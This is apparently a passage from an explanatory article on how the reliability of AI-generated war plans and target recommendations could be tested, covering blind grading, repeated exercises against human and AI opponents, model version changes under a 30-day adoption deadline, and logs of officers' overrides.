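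Blind grading would fix the most obvious gap in the Las Vegas results. Outside officers would mark plans without knowing who or what wrote them. Someone would first have to put all the plans in the same format, because a set of ten polished options would reveal that a machine wrote them. Two graders should mark each plan so that researchers can see how often they agree. Even then, the graders can judge only whether a plan looks sound to people with their training. They may mark down an unusual plan that would have worked, or approve one that the enemy would anticipate.

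Exercises against live opponents would test that. Organisers could randomly give each team either an AI's plan or a staff's plan, let the opposing team adapt freely, and repeat the exercise many times. The Air Force wants to fill future wargames with AI agents on both sides, which would make hundreds of repetitions feasible, but people should play the enemy in some of them. Otherwise the test would measure only how well one AI predicts another. Players may also take risks that real commanders wouldn't, because nobody dies in an exercise, and the simulated deaths depend on the simulation's assumptions. Niewood admits that the Air Force doesn't really know how to include the fog of war, the confusion and missing information of real fighting.

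The results would also apply only to the version of the software that was tested. The Pentagon's strategy calls for adopting new leading models within 30 days of their release, and Kane and Chaudhry point out that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the deadline without naming an office to check that the models are reliable. A careful series of exercises takes longer than 30 days, so by the time it ended, commanders might be using a model that nobody had tested in this way.

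Finally, armies could log every override, with the officer's reason and the information she had at the time. For whole war plans, the log would contain few cases and no outcomes for the rejected plans. It would be much more useful for individual targets, because a campaign with hundreds of targets a day produces plenty of comparable decisions, and analysts can often find out what a target was whether or not anyone attacked it. If an officer rejects a target because she thinks it is a school, they can later check whether it was one. They could then count how many of her overrides caught errors and apply the rule that works for scans, giving more weight to a school she spared than to an empty barracks. The log still couldn't show whether destroying the real targets helped end the war sooner.
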